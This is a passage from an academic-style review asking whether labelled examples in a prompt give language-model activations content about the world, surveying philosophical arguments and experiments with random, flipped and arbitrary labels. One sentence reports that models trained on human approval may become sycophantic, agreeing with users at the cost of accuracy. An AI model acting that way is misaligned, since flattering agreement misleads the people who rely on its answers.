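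Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks such results count against the theories that imply them. He targets the view that only models trained on human feedback can refer to things. Suppose that a pretrained model is already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning leaves its weights unchanged. On that view, the fine-tuned model refers but the identical pretrained model does not. Copies of the two models shared online would differ in the same way, although nobody could tell them apart. The problem is more extreme for prompts. Two users could paste the same line about Kraków into the same model, one after checking the news and the other after picking a city at random, and only the first would give the model's activations a function concerning Poland. This will not persuade a defender who already accepts that accidental duplicates lack content. But it does mean that the difference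 between a prompt that satisfies the first premise and one that does not lies entirely outside the model.

A false label can also meet all five conditions if the target is something other than truth. If the target is agreement with the prompt's labels, "Cusco" is accurate, precise and easy to act on. Reynolds makes a similar point about models trained on people's approval, which may become sycophantic, agreeing with users even when this makes their answers less accurate. Such a model responds very well to facts about what people like, but what people like is the wrong target for someone who wants true answers.

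A correction of the model's own answer is feedback in the full sense. Suppose a model outputs "Warsaw" and the user replies that the capital is now Kraków. A reply of "Incorrect" would also be feedback, but it would leave open every other city in Poland. Separate experiments test how well models use each kind of correction. The correction also depends on the user being right. As Reynolds observes of conversations in general, someone other than the model observed the world, and nothing in the exchange would reveal that person's mistake.

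Even a perfect correction lasts only briefly. Reynolds considers a stateless chat, in which the system keeps nothing after the conversation ends. A user gives a correct and specific counterexample, and the model revises its answer. The weights have not changed, so the next session starts where this one started, and no other user benefits. In Reynolds's words, the arrangement has corrective control only "for one conversation". Claude Code's project memory and OpenAI's stored conversation state can extend a correction to a later session if that session loads them and they affect what the model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that whatever a prompt confers is temporary, so the point does not refute them. It does limit what the correction could have selected, because the correction produces no state of the model that outlasts the session.

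Test results come closest to meeting all the conditions. Suppose a model writes a function, a program runs it, and the error message goes into the prompt. The message depends on the model's own output, so it is feedback. It comes from executing the code, so it does not repeat the model's mistaken expectation, and it may name the faulty line. The model can revise the function and run it again. Tests can be incomplete, and a report that three tests failed gives much less guidance than one that identifies the cause. A thermometer reading that a user pastes in before asking about the weather is evidence, not feedback, but it can still meet the target access condition. If the reading is yesterday's, the prompt only appears to contain a measurement of today's temperature. Reynolds calls a route decorative when it appears to use a source or measurement but does not really constrain the output.

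These cases suggest that the first premise is true of some prompts. But the prompts that best support it contain corrections, test results or news, whereas the argument was about lists of worked examples prepared in advance.

### Facts and beliefs about the facts

Even a good label usually reaches the prompt through somebody's beliefs, so when those beliefs are wrong, the label is wrong too. In Williams's story, Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw, and for a short while hardly anyone has heard. Someone writing a geography quiz then would still give the answer as "Warsaw". If people instead falsely believed that the capital had moved to Kraków, the quiz writer would put "Kraków".

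*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, draws a similar conclusion about language models in general. It argues that current models have serious trouble meeting the teleosemantic requirement of a suitable selection history. On its account, activation vectors in a pretrained model represent statistics about which words appear together, and fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and in annotations of the model's outputs. The paper holds that this does not show that models lack competence in dealing with worldly matters, and argues that understanding, at least, does not require states directed at the world.

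The case for this view is clearest when judges are wrong. Suppose the people who compare a model's responses believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Preference tuning will then strengthen whatever states lead to the answer "Sydney", although selecting for truth would weaken them. If the view is right about fine-tuning, it should also hold for prompts. A label in a prompt expresses what its writer believed at the time, so if it selects any activations at all, it selects those that lead to agreement with that writer.

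One answer is that a person can respond to a fact through a belief about it, much as a frog responds to a fly through the light reaching its eye. Whether they do depends on how they formed the belief. Reynolds holds that a rater's judgement provides correction towards the truth only if it draws on something sensitive to the truth, such as a check against records or a test result. A rater's approval alone provides correction towards whatever raters approve of. This seems more accurate than judging all human feedback the same way. A label copied from a current atlas depends on the facts in a way that a half-remembered one does not, even if both are true.

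Williams first asks what task the model is performing. After Poland moves its capital, "Warsaw" is wrong as the name of the capital but succeeds as the most likely continuation of the text. To choose between these descriptions in a way that isn't arbitrary, Williams follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who looks at what stabilised a system's behaviour in the past. Shea says behaviour can be stabilised by natural selection, by contributing to the system's own persistence, or by learning from feedback. On this account, an outcome counts as success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition to produce the behaviour.

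On this account, different feedback signals give a model different tasks. A model that has only been pretrained has the task of producing probable text, even if that text is often true. Fine-tuning on human feedback can give a model tasks that involve the truth. Williams therefore disagrees with the ICML paper about fine-tuning and agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière.

Williams's account gives less support to the idea that few-shot prompts supply feedback. A plain label is not an outcome of anything the model did, so it cannot reinforce the disposition that led to an outcome. Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in which the prompt gave Paris as the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. They found that the models answered by adding a particular vector to their activations. When they added the same vector while a model was processing a prompt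 about another country, it often pushed the model towards that country's capital, although in 37% of cases it had no effect. The example about France clearly influenced what the model computed. But the experiment does not settle Williams's question about which task the model is performing, because the vector would be equally useful for naming capitals and for continuing text in a likely way. On his account, the answer depends on the model's training history, which the example in the prompt does not change.

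Scoring the model's answers does not settle whether its standard is about the world either. Williams criticises an experiment by Chen and colleagues on the same grounds. They shifted two models' activations away from the values that corresponded to a city's true coordinates, and the models got worse at naming the city's country. Chen and colleagues counted true answers as successes, but in Williams's view they should have measured how probable each answer was as a continuation, because both models had only been pretrained. Similarly, when researchers report that the examples in a few-shot prompt raised a model's accuracy on factual questions, they have compared its answers with the facts, but usually after the model has finished, and the scores do not affect it. High accuracy is equally compatible with the model having had a worldly standard and with it having had another standard that true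 answers happen to meet.

Ruyant's account leaves even less room for a prompt to change what a model represents. Ruyant treats a language model as something like a scientific model or a map and asks what determines its target. If each particular use determined the target, nobody could misuse a map. A traveller who uses a map of Lisbon to find her way around Brussels is misusing it, because it still represents Lisbon. Ruyant concludes that norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents, and that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production which its makers constructed. By the same reasoning, a user who writes a few-shot prompt about colours or capitals would be using the model for a purpose without changing what it represents. But this conclusion is about the model as a tool for its users, whereas teleosemantics is about the states inside it, and what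 those states represent could differ from what the model represents as a tool.

### Whether the connection to the world is borrowed

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, most directly attacks the use of teleosemantics here. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article replies to the 2025 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*.) Cojocariu accepts that training involves real selection but questions what it selects for. A frog whose visual signal is wrong too often goes hungry, so the animal that has the signal also suffers from its errors. A language model, Cojocariu argues, has no such stake. Its human raters deal with the world, and the model is selected to produce text that satisfies them, so its connection to the world is derived from theirs.

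Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The signal in a frog's eye is coupled to the fly, because it stops if someone removes the fly. Fires are only causal ancestors of a model's weights. People who had seen fires wrote about them, but the weights don't change when a fire goes out. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. The settlers' use of words soon changes, since "outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum and "heavy" applies to different things in weaker gravity. The model will keep suggesting a step outside for fresh air until a later model is trained on text by the settlers.

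In the article's one sentence on in-context learning, Cojocariu considers it even more clearly confined to language than pretraining and fine-tuning, so the criticism applies to it more strongly. The Mars example suggests otherwise. Without waiting for a new model, the settlers could add a few lines about Martian conditions to the prompt, and the model might stop recommending fresh air at once. If a program inserted the current pressure and temperature into every prompt, the model's activations would vary from run to run with the conditions outside the habitat. This is much closer to coupling than to ancestry, because the prompt can reflect changes in the world that happen after training, which the weights cannot.

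Despite this reply, the charge of borrowing still holds in most cases, since the settlers would be the ones who noticed the danger and wrote it down. How serious the charge is depends on whether a system must have its own stake in the outcome for its states to have functions. On Shea's account, learning from feedback can give states functions, and the account does not obviously require such a stake. Cojocariu has a further reason for requiring more, because he holds that grounding begins with an organism's lived encounters and that language only coordinates with what those encounters have already formed. If that view is right, no amount of text could be enough, so the argument about selection is unnecessary. If it is wrong, the remaining difficulty is that the model depends on other people for its access to the facts.

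### The reply from testimony

People depend on one another in the same way. Besides enriched uranium, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention notions such as democracy and the university, which people learn from others and from social practices, not from direct contact with documents and buildings. They regard a language model as one more link in such a chain. They also distinguish how a state comes to have meaning from whether it has any. A model may need human beings to get states about uranium, but that doesn't mean those states are about uranium only because somebody interprets them that way. Grindrod rejects their account of functions, but he too sees no real difference between a model's links to the world through earlier language and many of the links that people rely on.

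This is a good answer to the claim that a label can only be about its writer's beliefs. A child may learn everything she knows about uranium from her teacher, who may mark her answers by what he believes. Her thoughts are still about uranium, not her teacher's opinions. A model's states can likewise be about the world even if the labels it learns from depend on their writers' beliefs.

In their Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge one of the comparison's limits. A language model depends completely on such mediation, which they call a substantial difference from the biological case. The child has seen metals and felt heat, so she can connect what she hears about uranium with her own experience. Reynolds discusses Mandelkern and Linzen's case of Izzy, who lacks this advantage, having lived since birth in a sensory-deprivation chamber with only a screen of text to learn about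 the world. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Izzy's words can still refer. Reynolds does not dispute this, but notes that Izzy cannot catch errors through perception, measurement or action, so a mistake that never shows up in the text will go uncorrected.

Another worry is that a chain of communication makes reference too easy. Søgaard observes that if causal connection to human text is enough for reference, then a model refers even if it has learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop. Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid this result by also requiring a history of selection. That requirement means testimony can establish that a state carries information about the world, but not that the state has the function of carrying it. Few-shot prompts were supposed to help provide that function.

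Testimony also differs from the standard-setting that the first premise describes. If a traveller hears from a mistaken guide that Cusco is the capital of Peru, she acquires a false belief about Peru. Whether her belief is true depends on the facts about Peru and on the meaning of "capital", which she and the guide share with other speakers, and the guide determines neither. For the label "Cusco" to be a mistake in the same way, the words in the prompt must already have their ordinary meanings for the model. If they do, that is a result of its training. The examples then help to pick out which existing standard applies, such as naming the capital rather than the largest city, but they do not create a new one.

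A defender could accept this more modest role for labels if the model does treat them as testimony. People who learn from others defer to those who know better. A traveller, for example, will usually stop believing something her guide said if every atlas contradicts it. Søgaard reports that the philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks a chatbot can share human concepts only if it defers to experts. A model that treated labels as testimony would likewise tend to resist a false label that conflicted with nearly everything in its training, unless the prompt gave a reason to think that the facts had changed. If it only continued the pattern, it would follow true and false labels equally readily, much as GPT-3 followed the rotated colour names.

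## Whether models learn from the labels in a prompt

The argument's second premise is that a model adjusts its answers to the standard the examples set. GPT-3's success with rotated colour names supports this, but that was one model on an unusual task. Classification tasks allow a broader test, because each sentence has only a few possible labels and researchers can change the labels without changing the rest of the prompt. Researchers have run this test on dozens of models since 2022, and their early results seemed to contradict each other.

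### Four ways to label one prompt

Suppose a prompt asks for the sentiment of film reviews:

```
Beautifully acted and very moving. Positive
I left after twenty minutes. Negative
None of the jokes worked. Negative
Funny from start to finish. Positive
The ending spoiled it for me.
```

A model could arrive at "Negative" for the last review in two ways. In task recognition, the examples show that the task is sentiment classification, and the model then relies on what it learned about sentiment in pretraining. In task learning, the model works out from the examples which label goes with which kind of sentence. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define pure task recognition by an equation:

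p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

The prediction on the left for a new input x depends on which label is paired with each input, while the prediction on the right depends only on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt. If the two sides are equal, shuffling the labels among the reviews would not change the model's answer.

Three manipulations help separate the two processes. The table shows what each would do to the labels of the four example reviews, and how a model relying on one process alone would answer the last line.

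| Labels | The four labels in order | Recognition alone | Learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Positive, Negative, Negative, Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Random | Negative, Negative, Positive, Positive | Negative | A guess |
| Flipped | Negative, Positive, Positive, Negative | Negative | Positive |
| Arbitrary | foo, bar, bar, foo | A guess | bar |

With true labels, both processes give the same answer, so a good score doesn't show which one produced it. If random labels don't lower the score, the model is probably relying on recognition. With flipped labels, the two processes give different answers. Arbitrary labels remove the clues in the words "Positive" and "Negative", so a model can succeed only by learning what "foo" and "bar" stand for in this prompt. Even then, it has to learn only which label goes with praise and which with complaint, because it already learned to tell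 the two apart in pretraining.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tried random labels on six models, from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, to GPT-3. They used 16 classification datasets and 10 multiple-choice ones, but tested the two largest models on only six of the 26 datasets. Each prompt contained 16 examples. They ran every model with both the direct method, which picks the label that has the highest probability after the sentence, and the channel method, which picks the label that makes the sentence most probable.

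Replacing true labels with random ones lowered nearly every model's score by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. On the multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, still kept 97% of the benefit of having examples, but it lost nearly 10 points on classification.

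Other changes to the prompt lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example sentences with random text from elsewhere, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When they used random English words as labels, so that the prompt no longer showed which answers were available, the direct method scored 5 to 16 points lower than it did with random labels from the right set. They concluded that examples help mainly by showing what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and how to lay out an answer.

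Min and colleagues acknowledge that whether this counts as learning depends on the definition. On a strict definition, a model learns a task only if it picks up the link between inputs and labels in the examples, and they thought their results showed that models do not. On a broader definition, models do learn, because adapting to the format and the set of labels also counts. The argument about labelled examples depends on the strict definition, because a prompt full of wrong labels shows the format just as well as a prompt full of right ones. A model that takes only the format from its examples is therefore not adjusting to any standard of truth.

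Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, suspected that averages over many datasets had concealed large effects. They varied the percentage s of correct labels in the prompt, measured the accuracy y, and fitted a straight line:

y = β₀ + β₁s

They call the slope β₁ the sensitivity. It averaged 0.309 across 17 classification datasets, so accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of labels they made wrong. Accuracy would then be about 31 points lower with all the labels wrong than with all of them right. Random labels in a two-way task are right about half the time, so they would lower accuracy by about 15 points, several times the loss Min and colleagues reported.

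The average itself covered a wide range. Sensitivity was slightly negative for some datasets and reached 0.815 for a collection of hate speech. On that collection, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between prompts with all labels right and prompts with all labels wrong. Yoo and colleagues also calculated how much of the benefit of examples depends on the labels being right:

(accuracy with true labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with true labels − accuracy with no examples)

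If a model scores 60% with no examples, 70% with randomly labelled examples and 80% with correctly labelled ones, then half of the 20-point benefit from examples depends on correct labels, a ratio of 0.5. This ratio varied greatly between datasets.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of method. The channel method made models less sensitive to wrong labels, as did a technique that corrects for a model's general preference for certain label words. Another part comes from tasks that were too hard for the models. Yoo and colleagues found that where sensitivity was below 0.1, the model could hardly do the task even with true labels. Wrong labels can't lower the accuracy of a model that is already guessing. Min and colleagues note that several of their models, run by the direct method, were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets. Averaging in such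 cases makes labels look less important than they are for a model that can do the task.

### Flipped and arbitrary labels

A model might ignore random labels because they contain no pattern, but flipped labels do contain one. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 examples per class. They tested five families of models from OpenAI and Google. They still scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would get 0%.

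The accuracy of small models hardly changed, even when every label was wrong, but the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Since nearly all the tasks had two possible answers, the false examples must have led it to answer wrongly on most of the questions it could otherwise get right. The accuracy of PaLM, a Google model that had only been pretrained, fell as low as 31%. GPT-3's accuracy dropped only to about the level of guessing, so the examples cancelled what it had learned about the label words in pretraining but did not reverse it.

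Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "Foo" and "Bar". This lowered accuracy much more in small models than in large ones. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights but well above chance with 540 billion. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored over 80% on RTE and on a hate-speech dataset, while two smaller models in the same family were near chance on both.

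The instruction-tuned version of the smallest PaLM model scored 9.6 points higher with arbitrary labels than the untuned version. But with every label flipped, no tuned PaLM model scored below chance, as a model that followed the flipped labels would. Wei and colleagues infer that instruction tuning makes a model better at learning new mappings but strengthens its reliance on the ordinary meanings of words even more.

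Pan and colleagues compared the two processes in GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights, using 16 classification datasets. They tested prompts with true labels, random labels, and arbitrary labels such as digits and letters. Because models tend to associate "0" with negative sentiment, Pan and colleagues drew a new assignment of digits to classes for every prompt.

With random labels, even the smallest models scored above chance. The smallest GPT-3 did so by about 10 points with eight examples. Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and prompts got longer. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly however many examples they had, but large ones improved steadily with more. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with true ones. The improvement was greater on easy tasks such as classifying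 sentiment than on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

These results partly reconcile the earlier ones, because most of the models that Min and colleagues tested were small, and small models rely mainly on recognition. The results also suggest that acquiring a mapping is easier than overriding one. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the largest GPT-3 could match its usual accuracy with digits as labels, but in Wei and colleagues' tests it did no better than guessing when the labels were flipped.

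Pan and colleagues caution that success with arbitrary labels shows that a model can use a new mapping, but not how it does so. The model might run something like a learning algorithm over the examples, or it might match them to a pattern learned in pretraining, which would be an advanced form of task recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task recognition and task learning compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. So the distinction reflects a real difference in how models develop, even if the mechanism behind task learning is unsettled.

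### What accuracy leaves out

A classifier's accuracy depends only on which label it gives the highest probability. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) also examined the probabilities themselves. They repeated the random-label experiment with LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, and recorded the log probability the model gave the true label at every number of examples that fit in the model's input.

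For film reviews, random labels lowered this figure by 0.51 in the largest LLaMA-2, which has 70 billion weights. The figure would drop by that much if the probability of the true label fell from 0.95 to 0.57. The true label would still be the more probable of the two, so accuracy would stay the same even though the model had become much less certain. The same model did worse with random labels on every task, with drops ranging from 0.04 on a paraphrase dataset to 0.80 on news topics. Across models, random labels almost always worsened performance on tasks the model could already do.

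Kossen and colleagues give several reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little damage from random labels. Min and colleagues did not look at probabilities, and they stopped at 16 examples, whereas the damage grows as the prompt gets longer. Only one of their models had more than 20 billion weights, and on some of their tasks the models may have scored close to chance.

Kossen and colleagues tested whether models can learn something that pretraining could not have taught them. Given private messages between two of the researchers, the models had to identify who wrote each one. These messages could not have been in any training data, and the models had no other source of information about how the two people wrote. All the LLaMA-2 models quickly did better than guessing, and the larger ones did best.

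This experiment fits the argument about labelled examples better than most. Who wrote a message is a fact about the world, and the true labels made the model's answers about new messages more accurate. But if someone had swapped the two names, the model would probably have learned the swapped labels just as well. In a separate test on sentiment and other tasks, Kossen and colleagues found that models learned "A" for negative and "B" for positive about as easily as the reverse.

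Models learned flipped labels well enough to beat guessing. Some smaller models did too, which contradicts Wei and colleagues' claim that small models do not change their predictions. But the models overall stayed less certain about flipped labels than about true ones, and the gap stopped shrinking well before the prompt was full. Stating in the prompt that the labels were flipped sometimes helped at first, but made no difference once there were many examples. A conventional learning algorithm would keep improving as evidence against its starting assumptions built up. Kossen and colleagues conclude that in the models they tested, examples do not fully overcome preferences from pretraining.

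They found another departure from conventional learning when they changed the rule partway through a prompt. Some prompts switched from true labels to flipped ones, some did the reverse, and some alternated. A model that weighed every example equally should have made the same predictions in all three cases once it had seen equal numbers of true and flipped labels. Instead, the models favoured whichever rule had come later. This preference is hard to explain as a response to the evidence alone, because the order of the examples should not matter if they are evidence about how to label reviews.

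Accuracy can also stay level because changes cancel out. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, gave five examples to four instruction-tuned models, including ChatGPT and a Llama 2 model, and followed each answer individually. They divided the gain from examples into three parts. Some answers became correct because the model stopped giving labels outside the permitted set, and some because it used a form of words that the scoring program could recognise. The rest of the gain came from the model getting better at telling the classes apart:

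(answers changed from wrong to right − answers changed from right to wrong) / all answers

Long and colleagues found that, on all nine of their datasets, examples in the prompt turned some wrong answers right but turned nearly as many right answers wrong. If 20 answers out of 100 change from wrong to right and 18 change from right to wrong, for example, accuracy rises by only 2 points even though 38 answers changed. Most of the overall improvement came from models giving their answers in the required form, and a detailed instruction listing the permitted labels worked about as well as the examples.

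The models improved much more at telling classes apart when Long and colleagues chose examples that resembled the question. The models' answers then closely followed the labels of those examples, and most of those labels were also right for the question. Premise two describes this kind of adjustment, but its success depended on a selection procedure that gave the model helpful labels.

### The pull of examples and the pull of words

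The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested flipped labels again on eight newer open-weight models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered questions from eight classification tasks, with up to eight examples in the prompt. The paper's main result is that a measure called the semantic override rate was exactly zero in every case.

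That result is misleading because Krishna Kumar defines the rate as the share of predictions that match both the true label and the flipped label. If a review's true label is "POS", its flipped label is "NEG", and no single answer can match both. The rate would be zero for any model, including one that followed the flipped examples perfectly.

With no examples, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B classified 90.4% of short film reviews correctly. Eight correctly labelled examples raised this to 92.5%. Eight examples with flipped labels lowered it to 47.4%, and the other 52.6% of answers matched the flipped labels. The flipped examples had a very large effect, but they left the model's answers split about evenly between the usual meaning of the labels and the meaning in the prompt. On news topics, which have four labels, 43.9% of answers were true, 20.8% followed the examples, and about a third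 did neither.

A half-successful override may not be a failure, because the prompts also contained an instruction to classify the sentiment of each review as "POS" or "NEG". A model that gives the true label is following that instruction, which the examples contradict. Someone who thinks labels should work like testimony might even want the model to resist the examples' labels.

One of the tasks also shows how much recognition can contribute. The model had to decide whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing. It got 40.6% right without examples, 78.4% with correctly labelled examples and 71.6% with flipped labels, so most of the improvement remained even when every label in the prompt was wrong.

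Further training can help a model learn labels that it fails to learn from examples alone. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports a test in which the model decides whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with the labels "Yes" and "No" swapped. In-context learning did very badly. Methods that updated the weights did significantly better, and the best of them combined fine-tuning with examples in the prompt.

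Researchers can measure the influence of label words without making any label false. In *On the relationship between the choice of representation and in-context learning*, Marinescu, Cho and Oermann (2025) used a search program to find sets of label words that suited a sentiment task to different degrees. For three emotions, a poor set was "biomedical", "malware" and "cloudy", and a good one was "fear", "angry" and "happy". They tested Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, giving the largest up to 40 examples and the other two up to 100. With three classes and no examples, accuracy ranged from 33%, which is chance, to 87%, depending on the label words.

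More examples generally raised accuracy for good and bad sets alike, even in the smallest model, though for some of the worst sets it stayed flat. The sets mostly kept their order, so a set that began with an advantage still had it after 40 examples. Marinescu and colleagues propose that a model's prediction is roughly the product of two factors:

p(label | sentence, examples) ∝ q(label | sentence, examples) × p(label | sentence)

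The factor q represents what the model learns from the examples, and the other factor represents what it expects without them. Suppose that pretraining favours "Negative" for a review by 9 to 1, and that flipped examples favour "Positive" by 4 to 1. The product favours "Negative" by 9 to 4. The examples have substantially reduced the probability of "Negative", from 0.9 to about 0.69, but the answer is the same. If the examples favoured "Positive" by 20 to 1, the answer would change.

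Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured both influences in the Qwen3 family of models. They gave each model prompts with twelve examples, once with natural label words such as "animal" and "food", and once with the two words swapped. Each time they recorded a margin, the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability for the label that fits the examples and its probability for the other label. The examples and the meanings of the words favour the same label when the labels are natural, so the margin is the sum of their effects, but they favour different labels when the words are swapped, so the margin is the effect of the examples minus the effect of the words. Half the sum of the two margins therefore gives the effect of the examples, and half the difference gives the effect of the words.

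| Weights | Margin, natural labels | Margin, exchanged labels | Pull of examples | Pull of word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The examples and the labels' usual meanings both have more influence in larger models, but the influence of the examples grows faster. The two cancel out in the smallest model. In the largest, the exchanged labels are favoured by a margin of 1.05, which makes the label that fits the examples nearly three times as probable as the other. This explains why Wei and colleagues saw large models follow flipped labels and small ones keep to the usual meanings. An ability that seems to emerge suddenly in accuracy scores can come from a gradual change in the balance between two influences.

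Gao and Gao also tested the post-trained version of the 4-billion-weight model. Both influences were about two and a half times as strong as before post-training, at 7.30 for the examples and 6.75 for the words, and their ratio had barely changed. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning favoured word meaning in PaLM, so the effect of post-training seems to depend on the model or the kind of training.

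The number of examples matters as well as the size of the model. Krishna Kumar and Liu, whose experiments come up below, both cite work by Agarwal and colleagues on prompts with hundreds of examples. Liu says the work shows that such prompts can overcome biases from pretraining, while Krishna Kumar says it shows that smaller models still struggle to override label meanings. Both could be true if the number of examples needed depends on the model, as the Qwen3 results would suggest.

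de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, asks what models do with long prompts on tasks where the meanings of words give little help. According to a summary from the DAIR.AI Academy, four models each made 1.89 million predictions on nine families of formal tasks, with up to 100 examples in a prompt, and accuracy rose steadily as examples were added. de Wynter argues that this meets a standard mathematical definition of learning, on which a learner must very probably become nearly right about new cases from the same source when it has enough examples.

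The models were less good at generalising. With many examples in the prompt, the choice of model and the wording of the prompt made little difference to accuracy. But the models remained sensitive to shifts in the distribution of the data, especially when they had to write out their reasoning before answering. de Wynter concludes that they pick up regularities in the prompt and that this is not a robust way of learning. This partly supports premise two. The models do adjust to their examples, but they may be adjusting to a pattern in this particular set of examples and not to the rule that produced them.

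### Sensitivity without correction

These experiments leave little doubt that labels affect models' answers, at least in classification. Labels must do so to be feedback, but that isn't enough. A photocopier's output depends entirely on the page someone puts in, yet the page doesn't correct the photocopier. A label acts as feedback on the model's answers only if its effect depends on how those answers compare with it. To act as feedback about the world, it must also bring the answers closer to the truth.

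*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows that giving every example in a prompt the same label can make a model answer wrongly. Six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion weights were asked whether a short description fitted a dog or a cat. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", the models got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were mixed. Qwen3 with 8 billion weights got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were.

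If every answer so far has been "cat", then "always answer cat" is a reasonable guess at the task, so Liu also tried examples labelled with a mixture of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". The models gave 42% to 67% of their probability to those five words and less than 0.2% to "dog". This is also a sensible way to continue the text, since "dog" had never been an answer. But it means that the models were treating the labels as a list of permitted answers, and this kind of sensitivity to the labels doesn't depend on whether they are right.

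Liu also read off a provisional answer at each layer of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights. In the middle layers, it was the right answer, "dog", almost every time, even when all the labels in the prompt were "cat". The labels then led the upper layers to replace it with the wrong answer.

Post-training may weaken this effect. Instruction-tuned models were still 52 to 87 points worse with one-sided labels when Liu gave them plain text. The gap was 18 points when a Llama model with 3 billion weights received the same examples in the chat format it had been trained on. The result differed between model families, and none of these models is nearly as large as the leading ones. In the experiments with flipped labels, larger models followed false labels more, though they might still be better at ignoring unhelpful ones.

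Gao and Gao's work suggests how a model can be so sensitive to labels without checking itself against them. They studied three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on two-way tasks with arbitrary labels. They copied activations from one prompt into another to find out which parts of the computation mattered. The process they describe has three main steps:

1. In the middle layers, about twenty attention heads copy the class of each example sentence, such as praise or complaint, to the position of the label that follows it. That position then holds both the class and the label.
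2. When the model reaches the new sentence, it computes the class of that sentence.
3. In the upper layers, about ninety heads match this class against the classes stored at the label positions, and copy out the labels where they match.

In their experiments, replacing one example sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08. Replacing it with a sentence of the other class, but keeping its label, lowered the margin by 2.87. The model therefore uses two things from an example, the class of the sentence and the label beside it.

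This process works like looking something up in a table. The prompt fills in the table, and the answer for the new sentence comes from the matching entry. The model does not need to compare any label with an answer of its own, so if an entry has the wrong label, the lookup returns it just as it would return a correct one. The ability to tell praise from complaint comes from pretraining, and only the name for each comes from the examples in the prompt.

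Gao and Gao traced this process in small models on one type of task, so other models, or models doing harder tasks, could still compare labels with their own provisional answers. A better test would check whether a label changes later answers more when the model would have got that example wrong than when it would have got it right. None of the experiments with random, flipped or arbitrary labels was designed to separate those cases.

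The lookup may also not extend to prompts like the one about capital cities. In Gao and Gao's models, the lookup switches on when a signal indicates that some label has occurred more than once, and when every label is different the heads mostly copy nothing. In the capitals prompt, each label appears only once, and none of them is the answer to the question about Mongolia. Kossen and colleagues think that labels may matter less in question answering for a similar reason, because the examples contain little information about the answer to a new question. But they point out that a capable model might notice that the answers in a prompt are random and imitate the randomness, so a false answer about Peru could still affect the answer about Mongolia.

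## How models respond to false answers in a prompt

Suppose that someone fills the capitals prompt with false answers and adds no verdict to mark them as false:

```
What is the capital of Kenya? Mombasa
What is the capital of Peru? Cusco
What is the capital of Norway? Bergen
What is the capital of Mongolia?
```

A model may copy the pattern and name the wrong Mongolian city, such as Darkhan, or it may still answer "Ulaanbaatar". The examples may also change the activations that normally differ between true and false statements, so that the model represents a false answer the way it usually represents a true one. This change could occur with either answer, so researchers have to measure activations to detect it.

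These responses have different implications for the claim that labels inform a model about the world. A model that copies the pattern uses the labels, but it would use any others in the same way. A model that answers correctly despite the false labels takes its standard of truth from training, and true labels may contribute as little to its answers as false ones do. It might still accept a label as testimony about something new to it. A change in how a model represents facts would be the best sign that it treats labels as information about the world, even though these labels misinform it. But that depends on whether the altered activations represent what is true.

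### Where a false label takes effect

The experiments with flipped labels showed that false examples can make a model answer wrongly, but most measured only the model's outputs. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied how the wrong answer develops from layer to layer. They used fourteen text-classification datasets and eleven models with 410 million to 20 billion weights. In the false prompts they permuted the labels, so every sports story might be labelled "business" and every business story "technology". The errors were consistent, so a model could learn them.

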